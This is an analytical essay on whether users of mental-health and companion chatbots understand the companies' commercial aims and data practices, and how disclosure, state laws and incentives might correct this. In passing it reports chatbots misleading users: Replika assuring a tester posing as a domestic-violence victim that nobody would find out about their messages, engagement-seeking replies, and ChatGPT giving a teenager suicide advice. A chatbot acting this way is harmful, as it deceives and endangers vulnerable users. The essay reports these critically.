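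Another man complained of a "greed factor" in therapists, who he said hold help hostage by requiring more appointments, and this made him more willing to trust a chatbot. He apparently did not suspect that the software was also designed to keep clients. Yet he was resigned about his data and said, "I can't stop it anyway." A user can be cynical about what a company does with his words and still trust its reasons for offering him help.

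### Users who had not thought about it

Seventeen of the 21 participants had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used their data. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and five had tried to. Some answers sound like guesses, such as one man's idea that "everything just goes into a big database". Being asked where the data goes may lead a person to form a belief she didn't have before. Interviews therefore probably overstate how many people hold beliefs about these companies, true or false.

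Asking an open-ended question avoids some of this problem. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans in the summer of 2025, all of whom had used chatbots for therapy or companionship. The researchers asked about the benefits and drawbacks of a chatbot's empathy before mentioning privacy. "Some" participants, which the paper defines as between six and nine people, brought up privacy themselves. The rest may have had concerns too, but privacy wasn't the first thing they thought of.

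*The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, suggests why users might not think about a company's aims. It draws on interviews with 21 people from around the world who had used chatbots for mental health support. These users created their own roles for the chatbots and used them to fill gaps in their everyday care. Someone who does this knows what the chatbot is for in her own life and has little reason to ask what its designers measure. If a researcher asked her about the chatbot's purpose, she might well describe her own purpose for it, as Kim and colleagues suspected people do when asked about a trial.

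### Users who understood the company but misjudged the risk

Almost all of Cao and colleagues' participants described chatbots' empathy as programmed, but almost all also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One explained that you can "fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because it is comforting. The researchers recruited only people who had perceived empathy in a chatbot, so other users may be less affected.

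Some users also notice design choices that keep them talking. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study told a chatbot to end the conversation and ask no more questions. It replied that it wouldn't bother them, which the participant saw as another way of getting the last word.

People who understand this much can still underestimate what others might do with their words. One man in Kwesi and colleagues' study talked to a chatbot about his weight and self-image, which he didn't want to burden his wife with, but when he thought about hackers, he worried about his credit card and his children's school. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability". People know that what they have disclosed is personal, but they struggle to imagine how anyone could exploit it. BetterHelp, for example, used the fact that people had been in therapy to find new customers. One woman, however,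 feared that her chats might hurt her when she applied for jobs.

Precautions can give people false confidence. Ten of the 21 participants took some, usually leaving out names and dates. A woman in her late sixties or early seventies asked her chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old character in a book, which hides little if she is logged in under her own name. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations*, interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, ten of whom mainly used Replika. One interviewee avoided sending photos of faces but thought nobody could trace text. Character.ai's records link every chat to a profile and an IP address, so a company may be able to trace text easily.

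### Resignation as a rival explanation

Kwesi and colleagues cite communication scholar Joseph Turow's finding that 75% of people wrongly believe that a website with a privacy policy won't share their information with other companies. A policy may therefore reassure even people who never open it. But Turow has also argued that many people hand over their data because they feel they have no say, not because they think the exchange is fair.

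A user who had misread the policy would be surprised to learn the truth and might leave, while a resigned user already expects the worst and would probably carry on as before.

One survey fits the second explanation better. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that US respondents, on average, disagreed with the statement that their chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private. Many of them had still discussed their health, finances or mental health with ChatGPT. The average could hide a large minority who did expect privacy, but most of those who shared such information don't seem to have done so because they trusted ChatGPT to keep it private.

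Someone happy with the arrangement would give the same answers as someone resigned to it. A researcher could tell them apart by asking whether they would switch to an equally good chatbot that kept less of their data. On a related question, survey respondents would not trade access to their emails, search histories and devices for premium or personalized features, and even $200 in value wasn't enough for unrestricted access. This suggests that people object to such bargains, although giving that access is far more intrusive than letting a company keep their chats.

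In Kwesi and colleagues' study, 11 people took no precautions. Five were resigned, five hoped their data would help others, and seven said immediate relief mattered more than possible harm later. Some people gave more than one reason.

Resigned users can be misinformed too. One woman thought that OpenAI probably sold everything she told ChatGPT about her mental health so that others could influence what she bought, but she gave no evidence. Others thought that protecting themselves was pointless. Yet one participant had found a setting that stopped ChatGPT from training on her messages, though she wasn't sure OpenAI would honor it. People who give up because they don't know about such a setting are partly uninformed, even if they sound knowledgeable.

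Chiu and Foote found a similar mixture among users of companion chatbots. Some were skeptical of the companies, some trusted them, some were resigned and many were ambivalent. One Replika user expected the company to use personal data "wisely and prudently". Several worried more about a company losing their conversations, which they saw as the basis of the relationship, than about it collecting too much data. Long-term storage was part of what they wanted from the product.

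Vecchione and colleagues attribute much of this resignation to a lack of alternatives. They found that participants who knew a lot about companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or careful than those who knew little. How people protected themselves depended heavily on the options each company offered. Several chose Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections that Anthropic, Claude's maker, advertised at the time. The researchers acknowledge that their volunteers may have been unusually reflective, so although the study shows that well-informed people keep using chatbots, it can't be used to estimate their share of all users.

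Some users knowingly accept how a company handles their data. One of Chiu and Foote's participants had researched the company's privacy rules from the first day and was comfortable with them. The altruists in Kwesi and colleagues' study are a less clear example. One Replika user hoped that her data would improve AI "even the littlest, tiniest bit", because she didn't want others to go through what she had. She sounds like a trial participant who understands that the research is for future patients and is glad to help. But a company that trains on her chats may be trying to make conversations longer. If so, she has an unusual purpose misconception, because she knows the company uses her data for its own ends but believes those ends are something like medical research.

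### How an app's description of itself shapes belief

How a company describes its product probably affects which mistakes its users make. Wysa's maker presents it as a "clinically validated AI" that uses techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, while Replika's maker calls it an "AI companion who cares". Replika's maker more often implies than states that the app can help with mental health, although the app includes coaching on grief and panic attacks and a section for people in crisis. Someone who reads Wysa's description has good reason to assume that clinicians also decided when the app should contact her, while a Replika user has less reason to assume this.

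Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, compared Wysa and Replika in a study of eight people who worked or volunteered in mental health and social care, including trainee psychotherapists and crisis-line volunteers. In summer 2023, each participant played a client in conversations with both chatbots, usually for 10 to 30 minutes. Seven completed a questionnaire about trust, on which Wysa averaged 42.7 and Replika 38.9, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.48).

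Based on the published numbers, the true difference in trust could plausibly be anything from 16 points in Wysa's favor to about 8 in Replika's, so the result doesn't show that people trust the two apps equally. The questionnaire also asked about qualities such as competence and reliability, and a person can find an app reliable without believing it puts their interests first.

Interview participants regarded the profit motive behind Replika and Wysa as self-evident. A trainee psychotherapist complained that an app went from being empathetic to "suddenly asking for more money". Another thought that Replika was trying to keep her engaged for its own purposes. A crisis-line volunteer wondered whether Wysa's poor replies were deliberately meant to push people into paying for a human therapist. Wysa's description as a mental health chatbot evidently did not prevent suspicion. But these were professionals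 examining the apps critically, and someone looking for help late at night may read the same description more hopefully.

A man who used the wellness app Flourish in Cao and colleagues' study said that if a company presented its chatbot as empathetic, he would assume its creators made users' security a high priority. By contrast, he expected ChatGPT to train on his conversations. Only "a few" participants, five at most, made this kind of assumption. It is risky because a company's stated purpose is weak evidence of how it handles data, and Flourish's own privacy label allows for tracking across other apps.

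Users of companion chatbots may form beliefs about the character without thinking about its designers. Chiu and Foote's participants generally trusted their companions but doubted the companies behind them. One said there was "no risk at all" of Replika telling anybody a secret. Another was happy for the companion to share their conversations "with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", as though the character would decide. In Moylan and Doherty's study, Replika encouraged such beliefs by assuring a social worker playing a victim of domestic violence that nobody would ever find out about their messages. Users who believe this are mistaken about who controls their words. Their mistake isn't quite a purpose misconception, since they may have no opinion about what the designers want, but it can lead them to disclose just as much.

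### Questions that would test the premise

Nobody appears to have published a validated questionnaire about what users think an app's designers are trying to achieve. A 2018 review, *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, found 14 instruments that measure some aspect of consent, including the therapeutic misconception, but all are for clinical trials.

Researchers could adapt questions from those instruments and from the 2007 list of what trial participants should understand. The table gives five example questions for users of Duskwell. The questions avoid the word "purpose" because a user might take it to mean her own reason for using the app.

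| Question | What it adapts | Answer that suggests a purpose misconception |
|---|---|---|
| When the designers choose between two versions of a feature, what usually decides it? | The purpose of the study | Which version makes users feel better |
| Why does your reminder come at nine o'clock? | The belief that doctors fit each dose to the patient | An expert decided that this time was best for people like me |
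| You and a friend see different versions of the app. What is the likeliest reason? | Random assignment | The app worked out which version would help each of us more |
| Does the app ever ask you questions that help the company but not you? | Tests that serve only the study | No, every question is there to help me |
| If you learned that the company chose the reminder's time to keep subscribers, what would you do? | Whether the information matters to the decision | None: this question shows whether the difference matters |

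Every question needs "I don't know" and "I've never thought about it" as possible answers. Without them, people with no belief would have to guess, and the researchers would count some of their guesses as misconceptions. The last question should also include an answer for people who would like to leave but have nowhere else to go, to distinguish resignation from acceptance. None of the five questions measures how well people estimate risk, so researchers would have to ask separately what users think could happen to their data.

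A single answer isn't enough to show that a user has a misconception. She might say that an expert chose nine o'clock only because that was the most flattering answer on the list. Researchers should ask people to explain their answers, as Dunn, Palmer and colleagues did with trial participants, and count a misconception only if the explanation also shows that the user thinks her wellbeing governs the decision. Before showing the listed answers, they should ask an open question about how the company decides what the app does, so that the list doesn't influence the response.

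The greatest difficulty is knowing which of the users' answers are wrong. Researchers would need the company's test results or design documents to tell. For example, a user who says an expert chose the time of the reminder would be right if the company had asked psychologists to choose it.

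## Whether disclosure or different incentives can correct the mistake

If some of Duskwell's users think a psychologist chose nine o'clock for their reminder, telling them how the company really chose it may not correct the mistake. Medical researchers have explained in consent forms for decades how their studies work, and many participants still misunderstand. Lidz, Albert and colleagues (2015), in *Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?*, attribute this to participants interpreting everything they hear in terms of their own illness. If a doctor tells a woman that a computer will assign her to one of two drugs, she may suppose that it will choose the one that suits her. If he adds that neither of them will know which drug she is taking, she may suppose that someone else is monitoring it.

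Extra facts don't help a person much if she can interpret them all to fit her original misunderstanding. *Therapeutic misconceptions*, an article for surgical teams, warns that a longer consent form may even make things worse by overloading people. It adds that the misconception is more likely when the person asking for consent is also the patient's own doctor. Wellness apps have a similar problem, because the company's easiest way to inform a user is often through the same chatbot that comforts her. Lidz and his coauthors think researchers should get participants to see the trial as a scientific test before giving them the details.

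### Twelve minutes on how trials work

Christopher and colleagues tried this in a randomized experiment in 2015 and 2016. They recruited patients with heart disease, cancer, depression, diabetes or high blood pressure and asked them to consider joining an invented trial for their own condition, closely modeled on real ones. Everyone watched a narrated consent presentation on a tablet, and half first watched a 12-minute animated slideshow on why trials work as they do. It explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, that doctors can't influence who gets which, and that blinding and limits on doses protect the results. It also explained that these features improve the science and not the patients' care.

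Participants then filled in a ten-item questionnaire on the misconception, scored from 10 to 50. The 74 people who had seen the slideshow averaged 24.9, and the 80 who hadn't averaged 30.9. (The paper's abstract gives the slideshow group's average as 26.4.) Changing two or three wrong answers to right ones would make roughly a six-point difference. The slideshow group included more college graduates, who tend to score better, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for education.

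Some researchers had feared that patients who understood trials would refuse to join them. In the slideshow group, 38 of 74 people (51%) said they would take part, compared with 45 of 80 (56%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to settle the question, since the slideshow could have lowered willingness by up to about 20 percentage points or raised it by up to about 10. People who would join and people who wouldn't had almost the same average score (27.9 and 27.8), which is more reassuring.

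The participants weren't deciding about a real trial, and they all answered right after the presentation, so the effect may not last. The comparison group also got 12 minutes less explanation. The slideshow clearly worked better than an ordinary consent procedure, but it supplied many facts as well as a new frame, and we can't tell from the experiment which of them caused the improvement.

Appelbaum, one of the researchers, said in 2021 that the result "sets the stage" for using the method in actual trials, according to Psychiatric News. He added that using it is also in researchers' own interest, because participants who later discover that chance picked their treatment get angry, and some have sued. App companies face less of this risk, since a user may never find out why the app sends her reminder at nine.

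### A notice for Duskwell

Nobody appears to have tested reframing on the users of wellness apps. Few of them would sit through a 12-minute slideshow, but Duskwell could show a short notice with the first reminder:

> We earn more the longer you stay subscribed to Duskwell. We try different versions of the app on our users and keep the one that loses the fewest subscribers. That is how we chose nine o'clock for this reminder. We have not checked whether it is the best time for you. We also give Facebook your email address and your answers about your mood, so it can find us new customers. You can turn off the reminder or the sharing here.

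This disclosure shows the user who pays, what the designers are trying to increase, and who receives her data. Like the slideshow, it ties the general point to something she can see for herself. "We use activity data to improve engagement" is also true of Duskwell, but she would have to work out what that has to do with her evenings. A company that had picked the hour because users slept better would probably be glad to write that instead.

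Telling users "I am an AI" corrects the belief that a person is typing the replies, and "I am not a therapist" corrects a misconception about what the chatbot can do. Neither statement corrects a misconception about its purpose. A woman could accept both and still believe that a psychologist planned the nine o'clock reminder. Yet rules and guidelines usually call for these statements. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) asks developers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and that it can't replace professional care. The association comes closer to addressing the misconception about purpose in its education recommendations, which call for teaching people that many of these products are designed to maximize engagement.

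A notice would do little for people who already understand the commercial motive. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants did, and stayed because they had nothing better. For them, the useful part of Duskwell's notice is the last sentence, with the two switches.

The notice might matter more to investigators than to readers. If a law required the notice, Duskwell would have to make an express claim about how it chose the hour, and the FTC could compare that claim with the company's test results. Duskwell could also cheaply test whether the notice changes beliefs by showing it to half its new users and asking all of them how they think the company picked nine o'clock.

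### Utah's limits on data and advertising

A law can also change what companies do without changing what users believe. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, bars companies from selling or sharing anything a Utah user types into a mental health chatbot, or any health information that identifies her. A company may still pass health information to her doctor with her consent, to her insurer at her request, and to contractors that keep the chatbot running, who must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. The law has no exception for users who agree to share with advertisers, so Duskwell's clear consent screen would not make that sharing legal in Utah. It also has no exception for the sale of a business, though a court might read the ban less strictly in a bankruptcy.

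The law also forbids a company to use a person's messages to choose or tailor advertisements for her, except to decide whether to show her an advertisement for the chatbot itself. If a woman writes that she can't stop crying, Duskwell could not use that message to sell her a weighted blanket, but it could probably use it to decide that this is a good time to offer its own premium plan.

The law covers only chatbots that generate their own replies and either claim to help with mental health conditions or would lead a reasonable person to believe they can. Woebot's scripted conversations would probably have been exempt, and some companion chatbots may be too. A company can also keep training its own model to prolong conversations, because that involves no third party.

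Utah's consumer protection division can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, though ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* notes that a company can use a detailed compliance policy as a defense. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* traces the law partly to an agreement in which the state let a mental health chatbot for students operate in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new product. Utah Code's *Protection of personal information* (2026) keeps the ban on selling and sharing unchanged.

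### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, is mainly about suicide and children. It requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, but the average Character.ai user spends only two hours a day on the app. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

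The law has no rule on selling data, advertising or designing for engagement. An early version limited "addictive engagement patterns", according to techyes' *California chatbot bill child safety*, but the phrase does not appear in the final text.

California amended SB 243 within a year. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which changes the central section of SB 243 and adds a chapter on children's safety. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting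 kids* (2026) adds that companies must assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it. The law also restricts targeted advertising to minors and makes companies liable if they fail to prevent emotional manipulation, which might cover a chatbot that pleads with a 15-year-old not to log off.

A time limit reduces engagement whatever the designers want, so it goes further than anything in SB 243 or the Utah law. But it protects adults only if a company applies it to everyone. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Most companies that sell to adults will presumably check ages. Another bill to amend SB 243 was still in committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

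Lawsuits may change companies' incentives more than any single rule does. The Associated Press reports that, weeks before the signing, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it deliberately designed features to addict children. A company that expects such claims has to subtract their cost from the money it expects to make from heavy users.

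### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Illinois targeted products that look like care with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban the same year, with fines of up to $15,000, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

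If fewer chatbots claim to provide therapy, fewer people should mistake one for a clinic. That weakens the first premise of the argument against wellness apps, but it doesn't change the designers' aims. The Illinois act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so Duskwell could remove any clinical language from its advertising, call itself a companion and go on choosing whichever reminder keeps the most subscribers. The ban might even hurt the more careful companies most, because developers that have paid for clinical trials want to offer treatment and the makers of entertainment apps never did.

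### A duty of loyalty

None of these laws requires a company to put its users first, but some legal scholars think the law should. Jack Balkin has argued that companies that collect personal data from people who depend on them should owe those people duties like a doctor's or a lawyer's. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea into a duty of loyalty, which would bar companies entrusted with people's data from using it, or designing their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

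The law would give the woman who thinks Duskwell's reminders serve her a right to the treatment she already expects, like the right a therapist's client has, whereas a notice would tell her she is wrong.

Suppose Duskwell's tests show that reminders at nine keep the most subscribers but reminders at seven leave people calmer. A loyal company would have to choose seven. If both hours were equally good for users, it could choose nine and keep the extra income. The case in the notice is harder because Duskwell never measured how people felt. If the duty applied only to conflicts a company knew about, companies would have a good reason not to look for them.

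Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen published the best-known critique of giving companies a duty of loyalty to their users in 2019. They pointed out that the directors of a typical US company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and doubted that anyone could serve both groups when the business makes its money at users' expense. The usual reply is that shareholders can't demand that a company break the law. A private hospital's owners want a profit, for example, but its doctors still owe their patients proper care. I think this reply works for a subscription app, which can make a decent profit from people it helps. It is much less convincing for an app funded by advertising, because the conflict would recur with almost every extra minute of a lonely person's attention.

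Khan and Pozen also found the standard vague, and I agree. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night may be getting comfort or losing touch with his friends, and his children might disagree about which. Companion chatbot designers have no ethics code like a psychologist's to settle the question. Legislators can make the duty more definite by listing what it forbids, such as obstructing cancellation or using a crisis to sell an upgrade, but then the list limits what companies can do more than the general duty does. In the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill in Congress, the part headed "Duty of Loyalty" consisted largely of limits on collecting and using data.

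### Paying for recovery

An insurer could avoid arguments about whose interests a chatbot serves by paying the company only when users get better. Suppose it pays $100 for each person whose depression lifts within three months. If 30% of people would recover anyway and 40% recover with the app, the company earns an average of $40 per user, $30 of which it would earn even if the app were useless. The company could also earn more by recruiting people with mild symptoms and, if its own chatbot asks the questions about mood, by encouraging cheerful answers.

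The insurer could instead give the app to a random half of the applicants, make the rest wait, and pay only for the additional recoveries in the group that got the app. The company would then need $400 per additional recovery to earn the same $40 per user. The insurer would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, and the company would wait months for its money. Woebot's founder has complained that savings from preventive care arrive too late for startups. Payment for outcomes therefore suits a large company backed by an insurer better than a new app with a few thousand subscribers.

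Public benefit status costs less but also changes less. In Delaware, where many US companies are registered, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This partly answers the objection about shareholders, since directors may accept lower profits for users' sake. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a user who thinks the company neglected her interests can't. Flourish has this status, and in the audit of goodbyes it never tried to keep users from leaving, but nobody knows whether the status is the reason. OpenAI's commercial arm has had the same status since October 2025.

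### What users could lose

The American Psychological Association wants policymakers to go further than Utah. In its advisory, the association calls for a ban on selling health or personal data that people disclose to AI systems, and on using it commercially without approval. It also wants limits on "manipulative displays of empathy designed to increase engagement". It asks developers to prompt users to take breaks and to restrict a chatbot's memory, so that people don't feel they are in a continuous relationship.

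Parts of the advisory are open to dispute. It attributes engagement to the "core architecture" of many language models without citing a source. The published work from Chai and Meta suggests that the cause is what developers reward in training, which is much easier to change. Restricting memory would also take away what some of Chiu and Foote's interviewees valued most. The association represents psychologists, who have a professional interest in how people see alternatives to their services.

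But it does take seriously why people use chatbots. Its advisory mentions the shortage of therapists, the many people without adequate insurance, and young people whose only private outlet may be a chatbot. Even people who have a therapist use them. In a 2026 survey, more than three-quarters of psychologists said that patients were discussing AI in therapy, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited took part, according to epocrates, and those with something to report may have been more likely to respond.

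How much a ban would reduce access depends on which income it removes. A ban on selling conversations would probably reduce access only a little. The chats in the Character.ai sale were worth at most about $1.30 per adult US account, though one bankruptcy is weak evidence about a whole industry.

A ban on using customers' data to find new ones would cost more. In the earlier example, an average subscriber was worth $100 and the company spent $50 on advertising to get her. If less precise advertising raised that cost to $80, the app could survive, perhaps with a higher price. If the cost rose to $110, the company would lose money on the average new subscriber. Free apps funded by advertising would have to start charging. If one earned $6 a year per user from advertisements, it could replace the income by charging everyone $6 a year, or by charging one user in ten $60 a year and keeping it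 free for the rest.

I would be most wary of a ban on designing for retention, since so many people give up on these apps too early. It would make more sense to let Duskwell test how its reminders affect retention if it also measures how users feel and drops any version that makes them feel worse.

Public money could replace some of the lost income. The association asks for wider insurance coverage and new funding for AI tools that support professional care, but it also warns against using AI as an excuse to spend less on human therapists. Someone who can't afford a $200 session would benefit from a free chatbot that didn't depend on keeping subscribers, though less so if her insurer then decided that the chatbot was all the care she needed.
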